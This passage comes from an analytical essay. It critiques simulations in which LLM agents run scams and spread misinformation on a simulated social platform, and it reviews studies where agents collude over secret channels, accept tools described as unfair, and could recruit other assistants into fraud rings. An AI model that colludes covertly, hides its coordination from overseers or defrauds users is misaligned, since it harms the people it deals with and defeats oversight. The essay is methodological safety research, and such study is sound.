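Ren and colleagues suggest that long conversations may wear down victims' ability to recognise fraud, but their figures don't establish this. The 40-round values are identical to the overall conversation fraud rates, so the table probably shows a running total of conversations in the same run that had ended in fraud by each point, which can only go up. If so, a platform that cut off every DeepSeek-R1 conversation after five rounds would have prevented about 82% of the successful frauds, provided the scammers didn't respond by asking for money sooner. They probably would, but some of those earlier requests would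 fail because the target was still suspicious.

### Why a restricted simulation isn't a bound

It is tempting to treat a restricted simulation as a lower bound on harm, on the grounds that real attackers can do more. The opposite temptation is to treat it as a worst case, because real platforms fight back. Neither works, because the missing resources and the missing frictions push the result in opposite directions. A simple formula shows how much this could matter:

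victims = users contacted × share persuaded × share of payments that go through

DeepSeek-R1's scammers contacted 75 of 100 users and defrauded 41. If all the victims were among those contacted, the scammers persuaded about 55% of the users they contacted, and every payment went through. The other rows in this table use invented numbers.

| Assumptions | Contacted | Persuaded | Payments that go through | Victims per 100 users |
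|---|---|---|---|---|
| As simulated | 75 | 55% | 100% | 41 |
| Frictions only | 25 | 55% | 50% | 7 |
| Extra resources only | 100 | 80% | 100% | 80 |
| Both, on a strict platform | 50 | 80% | 50% | 20 |
| Both, on a lax platform | 90 | 80% | 80% | 58 |

Correcting both kinds of omission can put the result above or below 41. The two also interact. Fraudsters buy old accounts largely because new ones have little reach, and they run many accounts partly because each can send only a limited number of messages. A simulation that added frictions without letting attackers work around them would probably understate the harm. One that added stolen accounts but no frictions would overstate it even more than the present simulations might. Adding them in pairs makes more sense, for example a limit on messages together with a budget for buying accounts.

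Frictions can also change comparisons between models or conditions, which are otherwise more reliable than estimates of an effect's size. DeepSeek-R1's lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet came mainly from contacting more users. If a message limit had held DeepSeek-R1's scammers to about 27 private conversations, probably as many as Claude's had, a success rate of 60.2% would have given them about 16 victims, slightly fewer than Claude's 17. The stricter a platform's limits, the more a model's risk depends on how persuasive it is rather than on how many users it tries to contact.

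Private coordination raised the population fraud rate from 17% to 41%, partly because the agents had more contact with users. If agents with and without private coordination were limited to the same number of conversations, and each victim paid once, only the difference in persuasion would remain, and the rate would rise by a factor of about 1.7 instead of 2.4.

A platform also couldn't bring the rate down to 17% by policing private messages, because a real gang can confer on another app, where the platform can't see it. The comparison measures how much coordination helps the scammers, but no platform can stop them from coordinating.

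### Giving agents a hidden channel

Two other studies do give some agents a private channel that the other participants don't know about. They help separate the effect of the channel from that of a harmful goal, which every malicious agent in the OASIS studies has from the start.

In Colosseum, the shared tasks are dividing up software tickets, scheduling meetings, and moving patients and supplies between hospitals. Besides the whole group's regret, Nakamura and colleagues calculate one for each agent, which is how much more reward it could have gained by changing only its own choice. Coalition advantage compares the two sides:

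coalition advantage = mean regret of outsiders − mean regret of coalition members

If the coalition's members have a mean regret of 2 and the outsiders 5, the advantage is 3, which means the coalition did better than the outsiders. An LLM judge separately scores the conversations for collusion from 0 to 5.

In the main experiment, Nakamura and colleagues gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel and no hint that they should use it against the others. They tested 19 models, each on the same ten random seeds with and without the channel. Coalition advantage rose in 11 of the 19, and on that basis they claim that most models tend to collude when they have a secret channel. But if the channel had no effect and each model's coalition advantage were equally likely to rise or fall, it would rise in 11 or more models about a third of the time.

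The statistical tests in Nakamura and colleagues' appendix support a more cautious conclusion. Across all the models, the channel raised the judge's score by 0.51 points, with a 95% interval of 0.35 to 0.71. Coalition advantage rose by 0.31, with an interval of −0.52 to 1.19, which includes zero. So the channel reliably changed what the agents said, but the tests don't show that it helped them gain at the others' expense. This weakens the seminar slides' claim that several models colluded as soon as they had a channel. In a follow-up with 50 seeds, GPT-4.1-mini did gain a significant advantage, but Nakamura and colleagues picked that model because it had already shown a large effect, and they call the result exploratory.

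Messages labeled as collusion can be innocent. In one example of what Nakamura and colleagues call unprompted collusion, an agent tells its partner which task it is taking and suggests that they avoid duplicating work, as a helpful colleague would. The secret channel also gives the pair more room to talk, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of extra communication. Giving the pair a second public channel of the same size instead would be a useful control.

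The results were much clearer when the prompt told the pair to maximise their joint reward. Coalition advantage then rose in 15 of 19 models, which would happen by chance only about once in a hundred tries, and the judge's score also rose by at least one point in 15 models. This suggests that the goal matters more than the channel. The experiment can't show how much the channel adds once agents have the goal, because the pairs with the goal always had the channel too. The fraud study varies only the channel, and its scammers always have a harmful goal. The two studies together cover all four combinations of goal and channel, but their tasks are too different to combine the results.

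The damage also depended on what the colluders controlled. In the hospital task, one agent distributes supplies to all the others. Nakamura and colleagues told some coalitions to damage the overall result even if this also hurt their own members. When the supplier belonged to the coalition, normalised overall regret rose to between 0.16 and 0.3, against a baseline of 0.04 to 0.09. Coalitions of ordinary departments reached 0.13 to 0.2 with GPT models and 0.07, within the baseline range, with Kimi-K2. The limits in the OASIS studies exclude positions like the supplier's by design. On a real platform, a stolen account with a million followers would give an attacker some of the same power without breaking any technical rule.

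In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026), the agents choose whether to accept special access. An agent playing a four-player game is offered either a secret communication channel or a secret strategic hint. The standard offer explicitly describes the tool as secret and unfair to the other players. The agent can refuse without penalty. If it accepts, it names a partner, and the tool becomes active only if the partner accepts too.

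Ten of the 12 models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused every offer. Both accepted much of the time when Zeng and Rudzicz described the same tools neutrally, as private and exclusive but without calling them unfair.

| Model | Channel, described as unfair | Channel, neutral wording | Hint, described as unfair | Hint, neutral wording |
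|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 58% | 0% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 49% |

Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, show the same dependence on wording. Wording can also lower acceptance, which fell to between 0% and 16% among the larger models when the offer raised ethical concerns about using the tool. A criminal offering such a tool would have no reason to mention unfairness or ethics, so the rates under neutral wording are probably more relevant.

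In the standard version of these games, the offer comes from the game's designer, so an agent might reasonably take it as part of the game. Zeng and Rudzicz tested this by removing the reference to the designer. GPT-4.1's acceptance of the channel fell from 100% to 52% and Qwen2.5-7B's fell to zero, but the other eight models that had accepted the channel stayed at 96% or above. Removing the instruction to maximise points and survival also had a mixed effect. GPT-4.1 then accepted the hint only 14% of the time but still always accepted the channel.

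Once the tools were active, the agents used them. Zeng and Rudzicz had four small open models play Liar's Bar, a card game in which players make claims about face-down cards and the next player can challenge them. With the secret channel, partners' challenge rate fell from 97.6% to 30.7%, and their scores rose from about 10 to 32 points a game. About 80% of their secret messages shared information about their cards, and 74% contained a promise not to challenge each other. Equality among the four players' final scores was also lower with the channel, at 0.60 compared with 0.74 without it, on a scale where 1 means everyone has the same total and 0.25 means one player has everything.

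This is a stronger effect on outcomes than Nakamura and colleagues found, and incentives may explain the difference. Liar's Bar rewards players for beating one another, so two players who stop challenging each other benefit immediately. In Colosseum's tasks, agents without a harmful instruction share a goal and have much less to gain from a secret pact. The incentives in fraud are closer to those in Liar's Bar, since scammers profit directly from other users' losses.

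Consent is hardly an issue for a scammer's own agents, because the scammer writes their prompts. It matters more for accounts that represent other people's AI assistants. In both OASIS studies, an agent is malicious or benign from the start and never changes sides. But in Zeng and Rudzicz's experiments, agents without criminal instructions accepted secret tools. They also agreed to join when another agent invited them, unless the invited agent ran on a model that refuses. On a platform full of AI assistants, a fraud ring might be able to recruit through ordinary private messages, and the share of malicious accounts could grow during the run.

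## How should a malicious minority be modelled?

Both collusion studies limit the malicious agents to a "reasonable minority". This could refer to their share of the accounts, their absolute number, their share of the activity or their position in the network. On a real platform, these can differ widely. A gang with 500 accounts among a billion has a tiny share of the accounts, but it may write half the posts in a group for job-seekers, and one of its accounts may have a million followers. In the simulations, the share of the accounts largely determines the other three, because all accounts get turns equally often and have roughly the same number of links. For example, ten scammers among 110 accounts make up 9% of the accounts, get 9% of the turns and have about 9% of the links.

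### Ten scammers and a growing crowd

In the fraud study, Ren and colleagues varied the malicious share by adding benign users to a fixed group of ten scammers run on DeepSeek-V3. In a separate experiment, they kept the share constant and made both groups ten times larger. The table covers both experiments. The number of conversations is estimated by dividing the number of victims by R_conv, which assumes that each victim paid once, in a private conversation.

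| Malicious + benign agents | R_pop | Victims | Victims per scammer | R_conv | Conversations per scammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 + 100 | 12.0% | 12 | 1.2 | 45.8% | 2.6 |
| 10 + 200 | 7.5% | 15 | 1.5 | 45.2% | 3.3 |
| 10 + 500 | 1.4% | 7 | 0.7 | 20.6% | 3.4 |
| 10 + 100, after 100 steps | 18.0% | 18 | 1.8 | 50.0% | 3.6 |
| 100 + 1,000, after 100 steps | 16.5% | 165 | 1.65 | 47.8% | 3.5 |

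The first three rows are weak evidence for Ren and colleagues' conclusion that a lower malicious share greatly reduces harm. R_pop falls by a factor of almost nine, but most of that fall comes from dividing a similar number of victims by a larger population. The three runs had 12, 15 and 7 victims, and counts would differ this much about a quarter of the time even if the expected number were the same in every run.

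The last column suggests why. Each scammer held about three conversations, whether there were 100 people to talk to or 500. As long as the scammers rarely target the same person, the rate is roughly

R_pop ≈ (malicious agents / benign agents) × conversations per scammer × R_conv

For the run with 500 benign agents, this gives 10/500 × 3.4 × 0.206 = 1.4%. Adding bystanders lowers each user's risk but doesn't protect the people the scammers contact. A user deciding whether to join the platform would care about the rate, while a bank that has to refund the losses would care about the number of victims.

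Limited capacity doesn't explain everything, because R_conv also fell by more than half in the largest of the three runs, from about 25 successes in 55 conversations in the two smaller runs to about 7 in 34. If conversations are independent, a fall this large would happen by chance only about one time in fifty. Ren and colleagues don't explain it. Perhaps interested readers took longer to come across the scammers' posts among so many others, so the conversations started later and had less time to develop. In that case a longer run would close some of the gap.

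A low share of scammers partly just slows the fraud down. If each scammer defrauds a fixed number of people per hundred steps, ten scammers among 500 users need five times as long to reach the same R_pop as ten among 100. A run of 100 steps represents only about five hours, while real fraud rings can operate for months. So a rate of 1.4% at the end of a short run is weak evidence of the eventual rate, unless something such as bans or warnings stops the scammers in the meantime.

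The simulator doesn't limit scammers to three conversations each either, since DeepSeek-R1's scammers made about 15 approaches each. With only 100 potential victims, they often returned to the same people, and their 88 or more frauds produced 41 victims. Among 500 users, the same number of frauds could have produced as many as 80 victims, an R_pop of 16%. The rate would then fall by a factor of about 2.5, whereas Ren and colleagues measured a fall of nearly nine times with DeepSeek-V3. This is a rough estimate, but it suggests that the benefit of a low malicious share depends on how active the attackers are, and Ren and colleagues ran the ratio experiment only with a model whose scammers are not very active.

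### The same share at ten times the size

The ratio experiment changes the share of scammers but not their number, so it can't separate the effects of the two. The larger simulation has ten times as many scammers at the same share. After 100 steps, its R_pop was 16.5%, compared with 18.0% in the smaller simulation, and victims per scammer and conversations per scammer were almost the same. Over this range, total harm grows in proportion to the number of scammers, and the rate depends on the ratio of scammers to users.

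Ren and colleagues go further and say that scale affects the speed of the harm but not its eventual extent. At step 50, 7.4% were victims in the large simulation and 13.0% in the small one. By step 100 the large simulation had nearly caught up, gaining nine percentage points while the small one gained five. It was growing faster when the runs ended, so it may have gone on to overtake the small one. Two points on each curve aren't enough to show where either would level off. The early gap is also uncertain, because 13 victims among 100 is only just distinguishable from 74 among 1,000.

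The comparison changes the number of links per account as well as the population size. Any two accounts have a fixed one-in-ten chance of being linked, so the average account has about 11 links among 110 accounts and about 110 among 1,100. About 65% of benign users start out linked to a scammer in the small simulation. In the large one, practically all of them do, and the average user is linked to ten scammers. People don't acquire ten times as many friends when a platform grows tenfold, so a fairer test of scale would keep the number of links per account constant. The larger simulation might then have produced less fraud.

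### Does harm jump at some group size?

A tipping point is a group size below which extra attackers add little harm and above which harm rises sharply. If one existed, a platform could focus on keeping every malicious group below it.

In the thousand-account study, Ren and colleagues report that a single malicious agent reduces misinformation while groups of more than ten increase it, a contrast they call a "phase transition". They suggest that one agent's likes and reposts lead the recommender to promote the few items that agent prefers, at the expense of other false posts, while a larger and more varied group promotes many items at once.

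The paper's results don't fit this description. With the number of initial posts held constant, engagement grew with every increase in group size, and beyond intermediate sizes each additional agent added less. If there were a tipping point, engagement would stay flat and then jump as the group grew. The plotted measures are therefore evidence against a threshold at ten agents.

The random network may explain much of this shape. The calculation that gave 65% coverage for ten scammers gives these figures for groups of other sizes:

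| Malicious accounts | Benign users linked to at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |
| 50 | 99.5% |

Coverage rises quickly over the first ten or twenty accounts and is then close to its maximum. Comparing only one account with ten would therefore show a dramatic change but miss the diminishing returns across the whole range. The recommender also shows posts to strangers, so links can't fully explain this pattern. But on a platform where each account reaches one user in a million, coverage would be far from saturated at 50 accounts, and diminishing returns might not appear until the group was enormous.

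The single-agent condition is meant to involve as many malicious interactions as the larger groups, but it may not. At the normal activity rate of 2%, a hundred agents take two turns per step on average, while one agent can take at most one. Unless the single agent did twice as much in each turn, it was less active, which could explain some of the advantage of large groups.

To show that a tipping point exists, a study would need to test many closely spaced sizes of the malicious group, with repeated runs at each. Near a real threshold, some runs should end in little harm and others in a lot. Removing the malicious agents partway through would also help show whether the misinformation keeps spreading without them.

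### Committed minorities in naming games

The idea of a tipping point has better support in research on social conventions. The standard experiment is a naming game, in which two players drawn at random from a group each choose a name for something. Both gain if the names match and lose if they don't. After many rounds, the group usually settles on one name. The experimenters then introduce a committed minority, players who always give the same alternative name, and see whether the group switches to it.

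*Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a committed minority could change a group's convention, using 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. Players named a face in a picture, earning ten cents for each match and losing ten for each mismatch, while a minority of confederates pushed a new name. In the five groups where the minority was below 25%, an average of 6% of the other players were using the new name at the end. In the other five, where it was between 25% and 31%, the new name reached 72% to 100% of the other players. In one pair of groups, one extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

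Centola and colleagues warn that 25% isn't a universal figure, and in their own model the threshold varies with players' memory and preferences. Players choose the name they have met most often in their last 12 interactions, a memory length estimated from how people actually played. The threshold is then about 24% and doesn't change with population size between 1,000 and 100,000. In supplementary simulations, though, it is a little over 10% when players remember only four interactions and 40% when they remember a hundred. If players value the new name twice as much as the old one, a committed group of less than 10% is enough. The threshold also takes time to appear. In a simulated population of 1,000, even a committed group of 50% hadn't converted everyone after 20 rounds.

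LLM populations give an even wider range. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024, later published in *Science Advances*), groups of 24 or 48 agents chose between two letters. Each agent saw its last few interactions and earned 100 points for a match or lost 50 for a mismatch. With Llama-3-70B, a committed minority of 2%, or one agent in a group of 48, could overturn a convention. With Llama-2-70b, it could take a majority of 67%. Llama-3.1-70B agents abandoned one of the letters without any committed agents.

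The size of the minority needed to sway the group depends on a shared preference that develops during play. Individual agents with no memory chose the two letters about equally often, so testing a single agent would miss this preference. After a couple of interactions, agents began to favour one letter, and the group as a whole then favoured it strongly. A minority needs few members if it pushes the favoured letter and many if it pushes the other.

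*Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) extended the game to larger populations and more names, using both LLM agents and a mathematical model of their collective behaviour. With a version of DeepSeek, a committed group of 3% could move the population from one name to another, while the reverse move took more than 63%. In small populations the threshold varied from run to run. As the population grew, the threshold could rise or fall before settling at a stable value. A threshold measured with a hundred simulated accounts may therefore not hold on a platform with millions.

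Flint and colleagues also found that a minority too small to impose a name directly could sometimes do it in two stages, by first moving everyone to an intermediate name. Such shortcuts were rare, with fewer than 10% of the two-stage routes needing a smaller total commitment than the direct one. But they mean that a minority below the threshold might still succeed, even if the threshold was measured correctly.

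### Why fraud has no obvious threshold

A naming game tips because each player who switches to a new name gives the others more reason to switch. Fraud lacks this feedback, since one victim's payment doesn't give the next person a reason to pay. If victims post warnings, each fraud may even make the next one harder. One scammer in a million accounts can still empty somebody's savings, so staying below the 25% threshold that protects a convention from dissenters doesn't make a platform safe from fraud.

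Players in a naming game also have less control than scammers over whom they interact with. The software pairs players at random, so if a minority makes up 10% of the group, about 10% of each player's encounters are with its members. A scammer can concentrate on a few promising targets.

Misinformation is somewhere in between. A false post with many likes looks more credible and gets more exposure, so each endorsement makes the next more likely. Marketplace ratings work similarly, since good reviews bring sales, which bring more reviews. Thresholds are possible in both cases, but where they fall would depend on the recommender and on how strongly people respond to popularity, and there is no reason to expect them at 25%.

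### How rare are malicious accounts?

Malicious accounts make up 9% of the fraud study's main setting and 10% of the thousand-account study. The closest public figure for a real platform is Meta's (2026) estimate that fake accounts made up about 4% of Facebook's worldwide daily active people in the third quarter of 2025 and 5% in the fourth. By this comparison, the simulated shares look only about twice as high as they should be.

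But some fake accounts aren't malicious. In Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, the category includes personal profiles that people have created for a business or a pet. It also leaves out some malicious accounts, such as those of scammers who use a real name or have stolen somebody's profile. So the malicious share could be higher or lower than the 5%, which also covers all kinds of abuse, including spam.

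Counts of removed accounts are larger and harder to interpret. According to the trade site PPC Land, Facebook banned 3.5 billion fake accounts in 2025. Meta stops many of these within minutes of their creation, so few are present at the same time. Tech Times' *Meta Launches Major AI Crackdown on Facebook, Instagram Scams* (2026) reports that Meta disabled 10.9 million Facebook and Instagram accounts for organised fraud in 2025.

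Turning this into a share requires knowing how long the accounts survive:

accounts present at one time = accounts removed per day × average lifetime in days

The 10.9 million removals come to about 30,000 a day. Suppose each account lasted 30 days and the platform had two billion users. About 900,000 fraud accounts would then be present at any time, or one in 2,200. That is 0.045%, some 200 times lower than in the fraud study. The lifetime and the number of users are assumptions, and accounts that Meta never caught would raise the figure. Even if the true share is ten times higher, it is still far below anything in the ratio experiment, where the lowest share was 2%. (It also matters for defences, because when attackers are this rare, false alarms can easily outnumber the attackers a detector catches.)

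The simulations have far too few attackers, even though attackers make up far too large a share of the whole platform. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes the removal of about 9,000 assets that a single terrorist organisation was using to try to re-establish itself on the platform. This wasn't a fraud ring, but it shows how large one coordinated operation can be.

A reasonable defence of the 9% figure is that malicious accounts aren't spread evenly. Somebody who posts in a group for cheap rental flats may meet a much higher share of scammers than the platform average, and a simulation of 110 accounts might be a fair model of such a group. Its R_pop would then apply only to people in similar groups, and a forecast for the whole platform would also require the number of those people. Neither collusion study presents its population this way.

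### Equal activity and a random network

Real accounts differ greatly in how active they are. Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg, in *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter* (2024), studied 664,391 registered US voters during the 2020 election and found that 2,107 of them, about 0.3%, shared 80% of the fake news. In the thousand-account study, every agent is equally active on average. At each step, an agent has a 10% chance of entering an active state, and in that state it has a 20% chance of acting. Over a hundred steps, agents act twice on average, and fewer than one in a hundred acts more than six times. The busiest 0.3% would account for only about 1% of all actions.

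The supersharers were real voters who mostly reposted by hand, so they correspond to benign agents, not malicious ones. This suggests that a malicious group on a real platform may not need a hundred accounts to spread a false story if it can get the story in front of a few people who repost everything. The simulations can hardly produce this route to harm. A simulation in which all agents are equally active would underestimate how well it works and overestimate the value of having many accounts.

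Exposure is also uneven. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) found that 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposures to posts from Russia's influence campaign on Twitter during the 2016 US election. For fraud, such concentration would tend to lower R_pop, because the scammers would keep reaching the same people. DeepSeek-R1's scammers reached 75 of 100 users with their 147 approaches. If 70% of those approaches had gone to ten users, and the rest to others at random, the scammers would have reached about 45. The heavily exposed users might lose much more, but R_pop wouldn't show it.

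The random network also removes inequality in how many links accounts have. With 110 accounts and a one-in-ten chance of each link, most accounts have between 5 and 17 links, and none is a hub. A hub would change what a given malicious share can do, because one scammer linked to 65 benign users would reach as many of them as ten average scammers together.

The recommender can't create hubs either, because its bonus for popular authors starts at about a thousand followers. If follower counts come from the simulated network, nobody in a population of 110 can have that many, and a typical account in the thousand-account study has only about a hundred links.

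A random network also has no communities. On a real platform, a person's friends tend to know each other, which could help or hinder a scam. A scam may spread easily inside a church group whose members trust one another, but a warning would travel just as fast, and the scam may never leave the group.

Network density has only a small effect on the threshold in naming games. In simulations by Centola and colleagues with a thousand players, reducing the number of neighbours to ten lowered the threshold slightly, but it stayed above 20%. Every player had the same number of neighbours, so these simulations don't test the effect of hubs. Other kinds of structure can matter more. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) reports effects of both network shape and the movement of agents. It uses simple programmed agents instead of LLMs so that each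 mechanism can be switched off in turn. The paper describes LLM-based social simulation as still unreliable and cites recent assessments that favour combining LLMs with programmed agents.

### What a study should vary and report

Combining programmed agents with LLMs would make it practical to simulate realistic malicious shares. With ten scammers and a malicious share of one in 2,200, a simulation needs about 22,000 benign accounts, most of which would never hear from a scammer. Programmed agents, which take little compute, could run the benign accounts, and an LLM could take over an account when a scammer contacts it.

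| Quantity | In the collusion studies | A more informative range |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious share | 2% to 9% in the ratio experiment | From 10% down to 0.05%, by adding benign accounts |
| Number of attackers | 10 or 100 for fraud; 1 to 100 for misinformation | 1 to several hundred, with the number of benign accounts fixed |
| Activity | Equal turns for every account | A skewed distribution based on platform data, for both malicious and benign accounts |
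| Links | One-in-ten chance for each pair | A fixed average number of links, with and without hubs and communities |
| Attackers' position | Random | Random, at hubs, and concentrated in one community |
| Length of run | Fraud results at 50 and 100 steps in the scale experiment | Until new victims become rare, with the whole curve shown |

Testing every combination would be impractical, so the most useful experiment would probably be a small grid, with perhaps 3, 10 and 30 scammers among 100, 500 and 2,500 benign users. Each cell would have several runs, and the average number of links would be held constant. This would show whether victims per scammer stay constant, as the existing runs suggest, and at what density scammers start to interfere with one another. Running the grid with both DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 would test whether a low malicious share protects users less when the attackers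 are more active.

Besides R_pop, each run should report the number of victims, the number of different users the scammers contacted, and the number of conversations and successful frauds per scammer. With these figures, a reader who knows what share of a platform's users are malicious can recalculate the rate for that platform. R_pop alone isn't enough to do this.

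## Do simulated victims behave like real users?

In one experiment from the fraud study, Ren and colleagues kept the scammers the same and changed only the language model playing the ordinary users. The population fraud rate fell from 11% to 1%, a larger change than the 2.4-fold increase from letting the scammers confer in private. Any forecast for a real platform therefore depends on whether the simulated users fall for scams about as often as people do.

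### The same scammers with three sets of victims

The scammers in this experiment ran on DeepSeek-V3. The capability scores in the table are averages over tests of coding, mathematics, reasoning and similar skills. The intervals come from the Wilson formula.

| Model playing the benign users | Capability score | R_pop | 95% interval for R_pop | R_conv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.43 | 11% | 6–19% | 45.8% |
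| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.50 | 4% | 2–10% | 9.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.73 | 1% | 0–5% | 0.0% |

The fall from 11 victims to 4 could just about be chance, but the fall from 11 to 1 almost certainly isn't. The conversation fraud rates are firmer evidence. If all four of the larger Qwen model's victims paid in private, its 9.8% rate corresponds to 4 frauds in 41 conversations, compared with 11 in 24 for the smaller model. In that case, the scammers talked to more of the users played by the larger model but persuaded fewer of them. The two Qwen models are close in general capability, so even a modest change of victim model can make a big difference.

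The last row is harder to interpret because DeepSeek-V3 played both the scammers and the victims. It also wrote the posts that the scams start from, so these victims were reading text much like their own. Testing a different strong model as the victims would show whether capability or familiarity protected them. Ren and colleagues also report this experiment for only one scammer model. DeepSeek-R1 defrauded 41% of the users played by Qwen-2.5-32B, but we don't know how it would do against the other two victim models.

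Ren and colleagues usually use Qwen-2.5-32B for the benign users, but they don't compare it with human victims. Their main results greatly overstate the danger if people are as wary as DeepSeek-V3, and understate it if people are more gullible than Qwen-2.5-32B.

### What goes into a simulated user

An LLM writes a profile for each benign user. As in the thousand-account study, the profile includes a gender, an age and Big Five personality traits, here scored from 1 to 10. It also includes a bank card number, a PIN and an account balance. The example in the paper is a 27-year-old woman with an agreeableness of 9, a neuroticism of 3 and $3,570.83 in the bank. Each agent is instructed to act consistently with its description.

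This makes the agents different from one another, but it doesn't calibrate them. If very agreeable people paid scammers one and a half times as often as disagreeable people, a calibrated population would reproduce that ratio and the overall share of people who pay. In the fraud study, the effect of an agreeableness of 9 depends on how Qwen responds to the phrase, and Ren and colleagues don't report whether the more agreeable agents paid more often.

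The profiles also leave out much of what makes a person a good target. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from Southeast Asian compounds that run romance-baiting scams. In these scams, the scammer builds an emotional bond with the victim before steering them into a fake investment. The operators screen their targets for money and for susceptibility, such as loneliness. The simulated users' profiles include a bank balance but not loneliness, debt or a recent bereavement, and none of the users is older than 65.

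The balance is also only a number in a prompt. An agent that sends it all to a stranger doesn't have to find next month's rent or explain the loss to a spouse, which might make agents careless with money. The short list of permitted actions may also make sending money look like a normal part of using the site. But the transfer action includes a field for stating whether the agent agrees to the request, which is a reminder that it can refuse. It is hard to say which way these features bias the result overall.

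Varied profiles also do not guarantee varied behaviour. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, a review by Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), cites evidence that models drift back towards generic, socially approved answers whatever persona they have. Pushing them harder to stay in character can produce caricatures.

### Do long conversations build trust?

Ren and colleagues offer two explanations for the higher fraud rates in longer conversations: a long exchange may strengthen the victim's trust, and it may weaken the model's ability to recognise fraud. The first might carry over to a real platform, because people also come to trust someone they talk to a lot. The second would be a weakness of the software, in which an early warning sign influences the next reply less and less as friendly messages fill the prompt.

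The figures don't require either explanation. Longer conversations also give the scammer more chances. If the victim has the same small chance h of paying in every round, the share of conversations that have ended in fraud after n rounds is

1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

Setting h at 2.3% reproduces the 40-round figure for DeepSeek-R1's scammers, and the other rows then follow without further adjustment:

| Rounds | DeepSeek-R1's scammers | Constant 2.3% chance per round |
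|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10.8% | 10.9% |
| 10 | 26.5% | 20.6% |
| 20 | 37.3% | 36.9% |
| 30 | 43.3% | 49.9% |
| 40 | 60.2% | 60.2% |

A victim who never becomes more trusting or more confused would produce almost the same curve. This holds whether the published figures are a running total, as seems likely, or come from separate runs with different limits. The curve for Claude 4 Sonnet is less smooth, staying at 45.9% between 20 and 30 rounds and then jumping to 76.5%. Steadily growing trust or confusion wouldn't produce that pause. The scammers may have saved their requests for late in the conversation, or the last column may include conversations longer than 40 rounds.

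An experiment could separate the explanations by varying what the scammer and victim discuss before the request for money. In one version, they would chat about the weather for 30 rounds. In another, the scammer would spend those rounds building a friendship. If both versions raised the fraud rate equally, length alone would be responsible. A third version could repeat the scammer's first suspicious message just before the request. If that brought the rate back down, the model had probably lost track of that message.

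Even if trust does grow, the timescale is very different. If each round takes one three-minute step, 40 rounds last two hours, while the operators Gressel and colleagues studied spend weeks or months on a victim. That gives a real victim time to sleep on a decision or mention the new friend to a relative.

### How people respond to persuasive AI

Several research teams have measured how people respond to AI-written scams and arguments. The simplest experiments use phishing emails, which try to get the reader to click on a malicious link. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) tested such emails on 112 people who had signed up for a study. Emails written by GPT-4 got clicks from 30–44% of recipients, compared with 69–79% for emails that people wrote by hand using a set of rules for exploiting mental shortcuts, and 19–28% for generic phishing emails. In *Evaluating Large Language Models'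 Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), AI matched human experts. Emails from each got clicks from 54% of recipients, against 12% for the control emails. Having a person check and edit the AI's emails raised the rate by only two percentage points.

Gressel and colleagues tested the trust-building part of a romance scam. For seven days, 22 people exchanged messages with two partners they believed were human, one of whom was actually an LLM agent. They reported more trust in the agent, and 46% carried out a task at its request, compared with 18% for the human operator. If everyone received one request from each partner, about ten people complied with the agent and four with the human. A gap of that size could arise by chance between 3% and 18% of the time, depending on how many people complied with both. The evidence for the difference in trust is stronger (p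 = 0.007), although it comes from the same 22 people.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiments, which cover 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first study, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about something neutral. Compared with that group, ordinary people recruited online moved opinions by 4.7 points, elite competitive debaters by 8.3, and AI by about 13.

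The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, which narrowed the gap to about four points. The gap disappeared when the AI had to write at a person's speed and keep its messages as short as a person's. In a separate study with real money, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children.

These experiments are good evidence that current AI can persuade people by text. But none of them measures the same thing as R_conv:

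| Experiment | What counts as success | AI | Skilled humans | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Devising and Detecting Phishing* | Clicking a link | 30–44% | 69–79% | 19–28% |
| *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* | Clicking a link | 54% | 54% | 12% |
| Gressel and colleagues | Carrying out a requested task | 46% | 18% | None |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, first study | Change of opinion, in points out of 100 | about 13 | 8.3 | 0 by definition |
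| Ren and colleagues (R_conv) | Simulated payment to a scammer running on DeepSeek-V3 | 45.8% | Not tested | None |

The 46% in the romance trial is almost identical to DeepSeek-V3's R_conv, but this is a coincidence and doesn't validate the simulation. Carrying out a task for someone after a week of chatting is a different act from sending a stranger money after a few dozen messages. Clicking on a link is an even earlier step, and many people who do it would go no further. The donations are closer to fraud in that people gave up real money, but they gave it to a well-known charity.

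The human trials also show why a control group matters, and R_conv lacks one. In the more recent phishing study, 54% of people clicked on the AI's emails, but 12% clicked on the control emails too, so the AI's skill accounts for at most 42 percentage points. Similarly, some simulated users might send money to anyone who asks. To test this, researchers could add honest accounts that ask for money, such as a neighbour collecting for a leaving present, and count how often the benign agents pay them.

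Hackenburg and colleagues found that an AI was less persuasive when it had to keep its messages to about 51 words and take about a minute and a half over each one. Giving a simulated scammer the same word limit would be a more direct test. If R_conv didn't change, the simulated victims would be insensitive to something that affects real people a lot, at least on political questions.

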